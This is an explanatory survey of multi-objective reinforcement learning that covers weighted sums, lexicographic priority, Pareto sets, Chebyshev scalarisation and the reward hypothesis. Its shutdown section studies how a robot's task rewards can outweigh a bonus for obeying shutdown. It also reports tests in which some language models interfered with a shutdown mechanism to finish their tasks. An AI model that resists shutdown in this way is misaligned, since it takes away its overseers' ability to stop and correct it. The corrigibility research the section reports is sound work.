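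A fixed threshold fails differently. With discounting, only the final step into the goal reaches the threshold, so everywhere else the agent just tries to arrive sooner and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action looks equally good for reaching the goal because the agent can always go there later, so it may never go. The tiny tolerances of Skalse and colleagues prevent this endless delay, but the agent then goes straight across the bad tile because 9 is more than 7.29.

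A longer maze has two rows of very bad tiles and two rows of slightly less bad ones, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A sensible agent might avoid only the worst rows, but it can't do so with one tolerance, because the loss from a detour depends on how far away the goal is. With the same numbers as before, the loss is 1.71 for a detour near the goal and 1.39 for one that starts two steps further away. A tolerance that allows the detour near the goal therefore also allows the one further away, whichever tiles are worse.

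Tercan and Prabhu's own method adjusts the policy directly instead of relying on Q-values. It chooses each adjustment to improve the current objective while protecting the more important ones. In the type of maze where the older methods fail to reach the goal, 4 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded 90% of the time. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 did. The method is an improvement, but what the agent learned still varied between runs with the same objectives and thresholds.

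*LPPG-RL* (2025) objects that earlier methods need thresholds suited to the scale of the rewards, and that setting them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. It adds that filtering doesn't suit continuous actions, such as steering angles, because the agent has to check every action. It proposes a method that adjusts the policy without hand-tuned thresholds of this kind. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives priority to the worst single cost on a journey instead of the total, which may be closer to what people mean by a safe trip. Its planner still allows a small tolerance at each level.

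### Priority for a shutdown instruction

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use strict priority to model a robot that should obey an instruction to shut down. The robot chooses both whether to shut down and how to do its task. They want three things to hold:

- If a person tells the robot to shut down, it never prefers to block the shutdown.
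- If nobody tells it to shut down, it never prefers to cause a shutdown.
- Its preferences between ways of doing the task don't depend on whether it shuts down, and vice versa.

The independence condition implies that the robot's utility is a sum, with one part for shutting down or staying on and another for the task. The robot can then avoid both blocking and causing shutdowns only if the shutdown part depends on the instruction, which in effect gives the robot a bonus for obeying it.

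Enough work can outweigh any finite bonus for obeying a shutdown command. If the bonus is 10 and blocking the shutdown lets the robot finish one task worth 4, it obeys. But if blocking lets it finish three such tasks, it gains 12 and disobeys. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but the robot would then have no reason to prefer better work, since infinity plus 8 is no more than infinity plus 3. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a pair of numbers, one for whether the robot obeys and one for the value of its work. The robot compares these pairs lexicographically, using the second number only to break ties in the first. It then obeys however many tasks are at stake, and still prefers better work among obedient actions.

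The result assumes that the set of possible actions is finite, that the robot maximises what it takes to be human preferences, and that it knows what the instruction is. When the robot can also defer to a person who makes mistakes, the result assumes that those mistakes affect only judgments about the task, not the preference about shutdown. The proof covers what a robot with these preferences would choose, not how to train one. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building in the top level, because a robot that learns it from examples may get it wrong. For instance, if the examples don't record the instruction, the robot learns to prefer whichever option people chose more often, shutting down or staying on.

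Shutdown tests suggest that a stated order of priority may have little effect on how a trained system behaves. Some language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Developers usually intend the system prompt to override other instructions. Yet most of the models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in a user's message.

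### Large sacrifices for tiny gains

The main objection to strict priority is that it gives up any amount of a less important objective for the smallest gain in a more important one. With safety first, the vehicle prefers a route scoring 1 on speed and 9.001 on safety to one scoring 9 on both, although hardly anyone would give up that much speed for a thousandth of a point of safety. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" strictly first. It might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

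Thresholds reduce the problem but don't remove it. With a safety threshold of 3, the vehicle treats safety scores of 9 and 9.001 as equal, but it still prefers (1, 3) to (9, 2.99), giving up 8 points on the other objective to gain 0.01 in safety.

For road safety, a large finite weight is probably the better choice. If a point of safety were worth 1,000 points of speed, the vehicle would still choose C over A and B, but it wouldn't give up 8 points of speed for 0.001 points of safety. However, engineers could set the weight too low, as Knox and colleagues found with crash penalties.

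Shakerinava and colleagues consider lexicographic objectives appropriate only when people can't trade the objectives off, and they think such cases may be less common in practice. The case for strict priority is strongest when the more important objective has only a few possible values, so that ties are common, and the less important one can add up without limit. A shutdown instruction fits well as the more important objective because the robot either obeys or doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues add that the instruction is clearer than "do not kill", and that people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

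Even here, the ties depend on the robot being certain that it is obeying. If checking its receiver all day would cut its chance of missing an instruction from one in a million to one in two million, strict priority would require it to do that and no other work.

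## Pareto sets and nonlinear trade-offs

Engineers who don't want to commit to weights or priorities can use a Pareto method, which returns every option that no other option dominates. For the delivery vehicle, these are A, B and C. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, explain that when users know their preferences in advance, the result is typically one best option. When they don't, the result is a set, and they choose from it afterwards. The Pareto set doesn't determine which option to choose or show whether the options in it are unranked.

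An option that beats all others on one objective stays in the Pareto set however badly it does on the rest, so with many objectives the set may exclude very little. When there are too many policies to list, engineers approximate the set, often by solving the problem for many weights. If they use weighted sums, the approximation leaves out options like B that aren't optimal under any weights.

### Picking one option from the set

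A person can look at the outcomes and choose, as the US lung committee did with deaths and travel distances. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that AI systems should balance several objectives in this explicit way. A commenter asked whether this was just a single objective with a more complicated formula, but saw advantages in keeping the scores separate, because people can inspect them and change the trade-off while the system is running.

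People can't inspect a set of policies every time a vehicle reaches a junction, so some researchers train one policy for all weights and let the user supply them later. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a single neural network that takes the weights as an input in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. For a building with nine heating objectives, the network covered more than 2,000 Pareto-optimal trade-offs, while a rival method stored at most 200 separate networks.

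Ambadkar and colleagues train the network with a small penalty that pushes it to behave differently when the weights differ. This can conflict with the weighted sum, which can favor the same behavior at different weights. The vehicle, for example, should take A at both w = 0.6 and w = 0.7. They expect the reward to outweigh the penalty where only a few distinct policies perform well.

A policy of this kind may also ignore the weights or return a poor option. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on simulated problems in which a city divides its resources among competing demands. On one problem with five objectives, a method called Pareto Set Learning achieved 99% of the ideal hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of possible outcomes the returned options dominate. Yet only 22% of its answers were undominated by the answers it gave for other weights,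 so a user who supplied one set of weights would probably have received a dominated option.

They also checked whether raising the weight on an objective improved the result on that objective. Their score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no correlation. On one problem with 100 demands, the network with the highest hypervolume scored 0.54, while a simpler network with less than a quarter of that hypervolume scored 0.82.

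A second rule, such as a safety threshold of 4, which selects B, can also make the choice. Finding the Pareto set first doesn't change what a weighted sum with positive weights selects, because the sum never selects a dominated option. It does help a rule that rescales scores to the available options. The long detour that made the vehicle switch from A to C was dominated, so removing dominated routes before rescaling would have prevented the switch.

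Some algorithms return one member of the Pareto set without any stated preference. *SURF* (2026), a paper on covering the Pareto front evenly, notes that gradient-based methods typically return one Pareto-stationary solution per run, meaning one from which no small change improves every objective at once. The solution can depend on where the run started, so the algorithm outputs a single policy even though nobody has chosen the trade-off.

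### The Chebyshev function

A nonlinear scalarisation can select options that a weighted sum misses. A common one is the Chebyshev function, which *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) credits to Bowman (1976). For each option, it measures the shortfall from an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and takes the largest result. The best option is the one with the smallest value.

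Taking the best available score on each objective gives an ideal point of (9, 9), which no route reaches. The number to minimise is then

max{w × (9 − speed), (1 − w) × (9 − safety)}.

With equal weights, the routes compare as follows:

- A falls short by 0 on speed and 8 on safety, so its largest weighted shortfall is 4.
- B falls short by 5 on both, which gives 2.5.
- C falls short by 8 on speed and 0 on safety, which gives 4.

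The vehicle takes B, as it does for any w between 5/13 and 8/13 (about 0.38 to 0.62). It takes C below that range and A above it.

The same function can select any Pareto-optimal option that falls short of the ideal point on every objective. The engineer sets each objective's weight inversely proportional to the option's shortfall on that objective, which makes all its weighted shortfalls equal. Another option could score better only if its shortfall were smaller on every objective, and it would then dominate the first.

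*Divide and Learn* (2026) uses a weighted sum for standard routing and packing problems but the Chebyshev function for designing hardware and software together, where the Pareto front is often non-convex. The Chebyshev function can reach more options than a weighted sum, but it doesn't help justify any of them. An engineer can use it to get B, but can also get A or C by changing the weights.

Since only the largest shortfall counts, a clear improvement can also leave the function's value unchanged. A route scoring (4, 9) would be as fast as B and five points safer, but at equal weights the two would tie at 2.5. A variant, the augmented Chebyshev function, breaks such ties by adding a small weighted sum.

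The choice also depends on the ideal point. Suppose a new route F = (17, 0) is very fast and very dangerous. The best available speed is now 17, so the ideal point moves to (17, 9). At equal weights, A's largest weighted shortfall is still 4, but B's rises to 6.5 and C's to 8, while F's is 4.5. Adding F therefore switches the vehicle's choice from B to A, even though the vehicle doesn't take F. A dominated route couldn't move the ideal point this way, because the route that dominates it scores at least as well on every objective. As with rescaled scores, engineers can prevent the switch by fixing the ideal point in advance.

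With equal weights and an ideal point with the same value on both objectives, the Chebyshev function ranks routes by the lower of their two scores. Routes with the same lower score therefore tie, which is another way a nonlinear function can fail to settle a choice.

### Averages and single outcomes

Suppose a route's utility is the lower of its two scores, and the vehicle may either take B, which has a utility of 4, or toss a fair coin between A and C. If the engineers average the scores of A and C before applying the utility function, they get (5, 5), so the coin toss has a utility of 5 and is better than B. If they apply the utility function first, A and C each have a utility of 1, so the coin toss has an average utility of 1 and B is better.

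The two criteria have names. With R for the list of total rewards in one run, u for the utility function and E for the average over chance outcomes, they are:

- **Scalarised expected return (SER):** u(E[R]), the utility of the average result
- **Expected scalarised return (ESR):** E[u(R)], the average utility of the results

A weighted sum gives the same answer under SER and ESR, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The two can also disagree when the utility function is less harsh than taking the lower score. In an example from *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two returns. Under SER, a coin toss between two extreme actions is worth log 25 and a compromise is worth log 16. Under ESR, the coin toss is worth only log 9. The three delivery routes would give the same values.

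*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when each criterion fits. A company that processes large numbers of videos a day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so SER suits it. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about its outcome that one time, so ESR is the better criterion. In the delivery example, SER suits a manager who reports yearly averages, and ESR suits a customer who depends on a single trip.

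SER can make a random policy strictly better than every deterministic one, which never happens with a single ordinary reward. It can also single out one mixture when a weighted sum does not. At w = 0.5, the weighted sum gives every mixture of A and C the same value, but if utility is the lower expected score, only the 50/50 mixture reaches 5.

Engineers who choose ESR must still define what counts as one outcome. If the vehicle makes two trips a day and they judge the daily total, taking A and then C gives (10, 10) and a utility of 10, while taking B twice gives (8, 8) and a utility of 8. If they judge each trip separately and add the utilities, taking A and then C gives only 2, while taking B twice gives 8. Mertens and colleagues think that judging each step suits collisions, since one hard impact can do much more damage than many light ones with the same total force.

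They tested all three approaches on a made-up scheduling problem in which three workers of different skill share three toxic jobs for 30 days. The ESR policy rotated the jobs and kept each worker's monthly dose near the limit, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER policy protected the two more experienced workers and left the least experienced with a high dose. When they combined utility functions applied by day, by month and on average, the resulting policy gave the least experienced worker the most toxic job even more often.

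The utility function's S-shape helps explain this. Once a worker is far past the limit, a further dose lowers utility only slightly, so concentrating the harm on one person can yield higher utility than spreading it. The researchers used a different learning algorithm for each approach, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms. They ran each only three times and call the test a proof of concept.

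### Why past rewards can matter

In standard reinforcement learning, the total reward is the sum of what the agent has already received and what it will receive, so the agent can ignore past rewards and choose the action with the highest expected future reward. With a nonlinear utility function, the best action can depend on the rewards already received.

Take the vehicle with two trips a day, and let utility be the lower of the day's two totals. The best second trip depends on the first:

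| First trip | Best second trip | Total for the day | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | (10, 10) | 10 |
| B | B | (8, 8) | 8 |
| C | A | (10, 10) | 10 |

The vehicle faces the same three routes on each trip, but the best route for the second trip depends on what happened on the first. Maximising utility one trip at a time also works poorly. The vehicle would take B first, since 4 is more than 1, and could then reach no more than 8. With a weighted sum at w = 0.7, by contrast, it should take A on both trips, whatever has happened before.

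For ESR, engineers can solve the problem by including the rewards so far in the agent's description of its current state. Kim and colleagues also define a new reward for each step, equal to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the running total. In the example, taking A first earns 1 and taking C second earns 9, for the correct total of 10. A standard algorithm can then maximise the sum of these new rewards. However, the resulting problem is much larger, because rewards can add up to a continuous range of totals even if there are few original states.

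This doesn't solve the problem for SER, where the value of an action also depends on what the policy does in situations the agent never reaches on a given run. SER can even give the agent a reason to abandon its own plan. Suppose the vehicle tosses the fair coin and it lands on A. Taking A has a utility of 1, while a new toss, judged by its average result, has a utility of 5, so the vehicle would rather toss again. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) studies objectives with this problem and treats the solution as a plan that the decision maker commits to at the start.

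### How learning can end in a dominated policy

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) uses an example called Space Traders to show how harmful this can be. A ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. It can travel each way by an indirect path, a direct path with pirates, or an unreliable teleporter. The table gives the chance of surviving each leg and the average time it takes.

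| Path | Outward: success, time | Return: success, time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The aim is to minimize average time while completing more than 88% of missions. Among the nine policies that fix one path for each leg, the best is to go out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, counting failed missions. No weighted sum selects it, because a random mixture of two other policies does better on both objectives.

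Vamplew and colleagues work out what an agent would learn if it stored separate value estimates for success and time and applied the 88% threshold whenever it chose an action:

1. At the far planet, teleporting fails the threshold. The direct and indirect paths both pass, so the agent takes the direct one because it is faster.
2. At home, the agent now expects to return directly. Going out directly would give an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and teleporting would give 76.5%, so both fail.
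3. The agent goes out indirectly. The whole mission succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9 units.

The agent has settled on a dominated policy, because the best policy has the same success rate and saves 5.4 units. The agent's estimates are correct, and more training wouldn't help. Its mistake is applying the threshold at the far planet without counting the missions that failed on the way there. Keeping track of past rewards doesn't help either, because every ship that reaches the far planet has received a success reward of zero so far.

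Vamplew and colleagues trace the explanation to earlier work on planning by Bryce and colleagues, who give another example. A plan must succeed at least 60% of the time. Its first step costs 1 and leads to one situation with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. In the more likely situation, the agent can succeed 75% of the time at a cost of 30. In the less likely one, it can either succeed for certain at a cost of 50 or succeed half the time at a cost of 10. The lower-cost option gives the whole plan a 70% success rate and an average cost of 27, compared with 80% and 35 for the other option. An agent that considered only the less likely situation would reject the lower-cost option because its 50% success rate is below 60%, even though the whole plan would meet the target.

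Each of the remedies they consider has a drawback:

- Under ESR, the ship would have to make every single mission safe, so it would take the indirect path both ways, which takes 22 units.
- The ship could choose at random before leaving, teleporting out on 65% of missions, going out indirectly on the rest, and always returning indirectly. This succeeds 90.25% of the time in 13.2 units, but the risk then differs a lot from one mission to the next.
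- An algorithm could keep every potentially useful policy and choose among them at the start. It would then need a way to follow that choice through later random events, which existing algorithms didn't always have.
- An algorithm could adjust the policy as a whole instead of choosing action by action, but such methods tend to produce random policies.

The example shows that an agent with a clear rule and accurate estimates can still fail when it applies the rule one decision at a time. It is a calculation for one small, specially built problem, so it doesn't show how often trained systems fail this way.

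### Recent tests of nonlinear functions

Nonlinear functions can also make training unstable. According to Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, the Chebyshev function often does so in neural networks. Its maximum jumps from one objective to another, so the direction of learning can change abruptly. Many researchers therefore use a smooth version, which replaces the maximum of the weighted shortfalls d₁ and d₂ with

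μ × log(e^(d₁/μ) + e^(d₂/μ)).

A small μ keeps the function close to the maximum, while a large one makes every objective count. Changing μ can therefore change the choice. With equal weights and an ideal point of (9, 9), B has the lowest score and wins at μ = 1, with 3.19 against 4.02 for A and C. At μ = 5, A and C win with 5.86 against B's 5.97. Engineers who adjust μ to make learning stable can thus lose the compromise they adopted the function to get. Murillo-González and colleagues vary the smoothness during training, using a smoother function when the objectives pull the network in conflicting directions. This may help the network learn, but it also changes what the network is learning to maximise.

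The smooth version has a theoretical advantage even when randomized policies make the Pareto front convex. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the smooth version lets users reach the whole front and control their position on it through the weights, whereas weighted sums mostly lead to the front's corners.

Results in practice have been mixed. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the smooth Chebyshev function with a weighted sum on a simulated running robot. Hypervolume was 1.00 with the Chebyshev function and 1.24 with the weighted sum, and average utility was 6.33 and 7.69. The paper calls the Chebyshev function's performance "comparably strong", although both of its figures were almost a fifth lower. The paper also applies the function to the rewards at each step, so the test provides little evidence about applying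 it to totals or averages.

Ambadkar and colleagues tried four nonlinear methods with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method that limits how much one update can change a policy. All four failed:

- A smooth maximum over the objectives either behaved almost like a weighted sum or made training unstable, and no setting worked across environments.
- A bonus for being far from a good earlier result was the same for every action in a given state, so it didn't help the agent tell good actions from bad ones.
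- Weights that rose as an objective approached its worst value magnified errors. If the agent estimated the remaining margin at 0.1 when it was really 0.2, the weight roughly doubled.
- Switching between linear and nonlinear rules during training caused abrupt changes in the updates.

They blame PPO's limit on updates, which relies on each update being proportional to how much better an action is than average. A nonlinear function changes that relationship from one batch of data to the next.

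Ambadkar and colleagues say the smooth maximum emphasises the objective that is doing worst, but their printed formula gives the most weight to the largest term. If the terms are quantities to increase, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the largest term belongs to the objective doing best. Such a rule would favour delivery routes A and C over B. The formula for the running robot may have the same problem. Either formula could be a misprint, but if the experiments used the formulas as printed, they didn't test a rule that favours balance.

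Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that PPO can work with nonlinear functions. They applied the smooth Chebyshev function to the reward before PPO processed it, whereas Ambadkar and colleagues changed PPO's calculations. Of the functions Jiang and colleagues tried, smooth Chebyshev was the most robust on fronts with deep dents. On a simple problem with a smooth front, their method achieved the full ideal hypervolume.

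It did much worse on two of the hardest problems, which had sparse rewards and fronts with dents and gaps, achieving 28% and 30% of the ideal hypervolume. None of the other three methods did better. Results on the first problem also varied widely across the five runs.

The ideal point is not known in advance, so their system uses the best result it has found so far on each objective, which means the target can change during training. If the delivery vehicle had tried only B and C, its ideal point would be (4, 9), and C would be the best route under the ordinary Chebyshev function with equal weights. Once it tried A, the ideal point would move to (9, 9) and B would become the best route. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the moving point can cause some instability, but report that the agent learns the best behaviour over a large number of training steps.

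## Which preferences a single reward can represent

Nonlinear rules are harder to learn than weighted sums, but engineers could do without them if the reward hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. A single reward could then replace any sensible set of objectives, although someone would still have to find it.

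*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that preferences fit the hypothesis if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four of these come from the theory of choice under uncertainty that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

These axioms are about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. X ≽ Y means X is at least as good as Y, and X ~ Y means the agent is indifferent between them. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

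- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: for any p above 0 and below 1, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some p from 0 to 1.

Independence implies that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed but is still hidden. If it landed on chocolate, the choice makes no difference, and if it didn't, the apple is better. Continuity requires that, for three ranked options, there is a probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

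Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function ranks every lottery by its expected utility. The proof shows how to build the function. For example, suppose a manager prefers route C to B and B to A, and is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives C with probability 0.3 and A otherwise. If A has a utility of 0 and C a utility of 1, B must have a utility of 0.3. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, but choosing them determines all the other utilities.

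This construction does not use the speed and safety scores. A manager who likes B best can give it the highest utility, even though no weighted sum of the two scores would select it. The theorem therefore guarantees that anyone who satisfies the axioms can assign each option a single utility, but not that this utility is a weighted sum of the engineers' reward terms.

### What fails without each axiom

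An agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences exactly. Bowling and colleagues point to the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 theory of utility without completeness. In it, a utility function can give the preferred option the higher number in every pair the agent ranks. But the function also assigns numbers to the options in unranked pairs, so an observer can't tell from the numbers which pairs the agent ranks. This doesn't settle whether a reasonable agent must have complete preferences.

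A single reward cannot represent cyclic preferences, because they violate transitivity. The tolerance on safety made Y beat X, Z beat Y and X beat Z, so a reward that represented these preferences would have to give X a higher utility than itself.

A limit on an average breaks independence. Suppose the engineers want the highest expected speed subject to an expected safety of at least 3, and rank anything that meets the limit above anything that doesn't. They prefer B to A, because A's safety is only 1. If a fair coin decides between each route and C, the mixture of A and C gives (5, 5) and the mixture of B and C gives (2.5, 6.5). Both mixtures meet the limit, so the engineers now prefer the faster one, which contains A. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and point out that such an agent may change its mind when a possibility becomes certain. Here, the vehicle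 plans to take A if the coin doesn't land on C, but once the coin has ruled out C, it would rather take B.

A fleet manager might reply that the limit applies to the year's average, so a single trip may fall below it. This is reasonable, but it makes the whole year the outcome. The manager can then assign a low utility to every year in which average safety falls below 3, and satisfy independence when choosing between lotteries over years.

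Strict priority violates continuity. With safety first, C is better than B and B is better than A, so continuity requires some mixture of C and A to be exactly as good as B, but none is. A mixture that takes C with probability p has an expected safety of 1 + 8p. If p is below 3/8, the mixture is less safe than B and therefore worse. At 3/8 it is exactly as safe as B, but its expected speed is 6 against B's 4, so it is better. Above 3/8 it is better because it is safer.

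Shakerinava and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The agent prefers a fast safe trip to a slow safe trip, but no gamble between the fast trip and a disaster is exactly as good as the slow one. The agent must track two numbers, the probability of avoiding the disaster and the expected reward.

In the 1950s, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity can always be represented by a list of utilities compared lexicographically. The list is not quite unique. If safety comes first, adding any multiple of the safety score to the speed score leaves the order unchanged, because speed counts only when safety ties, but adding speed to the safety score would change the order. So anyone who accepts these three axioms has to use either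 one number or a strict order of priority. A rule that applies a threshold or the Chebyshev function to average returns generally violates one of the three, usually independence.

### Rewards that depend only on the current step

The first four axioms give a utility to each complete history of what the agent observed and did. One could reward the agent for each rise in utility, as Kim and colleagues do, but Bowling and colleagues note that computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened. Most algorithms assume a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current step.

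The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markovian reward possible. Let t·X stand for step t followed by X. Each step t has a discount γ between 0 and 1, such that

1/(1 + γ) (t·X) + γ/(1 + γ) Y ~ 1/(1 + γ) (t·Y) + γ/(1 + γ) X.

This is easier to read in terms of utility, where it becomes

u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ × (u(X) − u(Y)).

Taking step t first can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse that difference or create one. The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are Markovian rewards r and discounts γ for which u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where h is whatever follows t. The discount may vary from step to step; for example, a discount of zero can mark the end of a task.

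A vehicle that makes two trips a day and maximises the lower of the day's two totals satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. For one trip, A and C both have a utility of 1, so the difference is 0. After a first trip on A, a second trip on C gives totals of (10, 10) and a utility of 10, while a second trip on A gives (18, 2) and a utility of 2. The difference is now 8, which is not 0 multiplied by any discount. Bowling and colleagues' result also covers a designer who observes more than the agent does. If the designer counts the running totals as part of each observation, the fifth axiom can hold.

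In another example, originally from Abel and colleagues, an agent moves between two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. The designer will accept any policy that takes different actions in the two states. No Markovian reward makes only these policies optimal, because if both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, and so is taking the same action everywhere. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the problem with two reward terms and a minimum for each. Action 2 earns 1 on the first term and −1 on the second, and action 1 earns 0 on both. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted total for action 2 on the first term must lie between 2 and 8. Always taking action 2 earns 10 and never taking it earns 0, so both unacceptable policies are excluded. Miura proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic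 policies from any set of unacceptable ones, as long as no policy in one set takes each action in each state exactly as often as a policy in the other. The method may need as many reward terms as there are unacceptable policies.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Even a weighted sum can fail to reduce to one Markovian reward if the objectives discount the future differently. In an example from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, a person chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

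| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, and again prefers to play for one day. Someone who keeps choosing this way plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

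Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose that each objective makes some difference and that the objectives' discount factors can differ. Then no combined preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, stays consistent over time, and is indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent. If two plans are equally good for play, the combined preference must rank them by work alone, so it has to discount the future at work's rate. If they are equally good for work, it has to use play's rate, and it can't do both when the rates differ. Pitis solves this by letting the reward depend on the past, which takes one extra parameter for each objective. In the example, the person would need to remember having already played.

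### When one reward can rank every policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start from several reward terms with a shared discount factor and a rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on those terms. They prove that a single Markovian reward gives the same ranking only if some weighted sum of the terms does. The proof uses occupancy measures, the tables of how often a policy takes each action in each state:

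1. Any expected return, whether from one of the original terms or from the new reward, comes from multiplying the entries of this table by fixed numbers and adding them up.
2. The rule looks only at the returns on the original terms. Two policies that match on all of them tie, so the new reward must also give them equal returns.
3. The return on the new reward therefore stays the same whenever the original returns do. For quantities that come from the table in this way, that is possible only if the new return is a weighted sum of the old ones, apart from a constant.

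A weighted sum passes this test at any weights, because the engineers can apply the weights to the rewards at each step.

No set of weights can reproduce a rule that ranks policies by the lowest of their expected returns. A and C both score 1 under this rule, so the weights would have to make them tie, which requires equal weights. But with equal weights, a fair coin toss between A and C also ties with A, whereas the rule scores the coin toss 5. The only exception is when one term is never higher than the others under any policy, because the ranking then depends only on that term.

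A single reward can't represent strict priority either, unless the lower-priority terms add nothing or only repeat or reverse the first. The earlier result, that a large weight on safety is enough, holds for a finite list of routes but not when policies can mix them. The formula 10 × safety + speed puts C first, as strict priority does, but it gives B 44 points and gives 44.92 to a slightly less safe policy that takes C on 36% of trips and A on the rest. A larger weight would correct this comparison but get another one wrong, because some mixtures are even closer to B in safety and still faster.

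How much this matters depends on whether a reward has to rank every policy or only put the right one first. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markovian reward. An engineer who wants B can assign a reward of 1 to B and 0 to the other routes. But the engineer has to know in advance that B is the right choice, and the reward doesn't help to decide between A and C if B is closed. Skalse and Abate prefer to require a ranking of every policy because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the policies that training might produce.

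*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses the same test to compare 17 ways of stating an objective. It finds that none is both easy to optimise and able to express everything the others can. For example, a bonus for random behaviour, an average reward, and logical formulas about what must eventually happen can each express some task that the other two can't.

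### Is scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues went further than Sutton, proposing that maximising reward in a rich environment could account for intelligence and all its abilities. They argued that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. In their view, methods for several objectives solve special cases, which a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would also cover.

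Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also objected that weighted sums miss some good compromises and that no single number can represent strict priority. Lu and colleagues showed that the first objection is much weaker when the agent may choose at random. The second objection is correct, but a defender of single rewards can answer that strict priority violates continuity and that few people really hold such preferences.

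Later results count against two of Silver and colleagues' claims if the reward has to be Markovian. Pitis proves that a single Markovian reward can't combine objectives with different discount factors, and Skalse and Abate prove that it can't generally express aversion to risk. Suppose someone wants to maximise the expected logarithm of a total reward, so that gains matter less the more the agent already has. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markovian reward has a total equal to that logarithm on every sequence of states and actions. A suitable reward does exist in some environments, such as one where only one path leads to each state, but the designer has to know the environment to construct it. Both claims are much easier to defend if the reward may depend on the whole history.

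Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and they value food more when they are hungry. This doesn't rule out a single reward, which can depend on the agent's state, including its hunger. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Pitis's result gives this conclusion some support, but again only for rewards without memory.

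The best reply in defense of a single reward is that evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet has produced animals with many drives. An agent with a single reward might likewise develop internal rewards of its own. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory, but answer that the agent would have to change its own internal structure, and that designers who can specify several rewards directly have no reason to wait for that.

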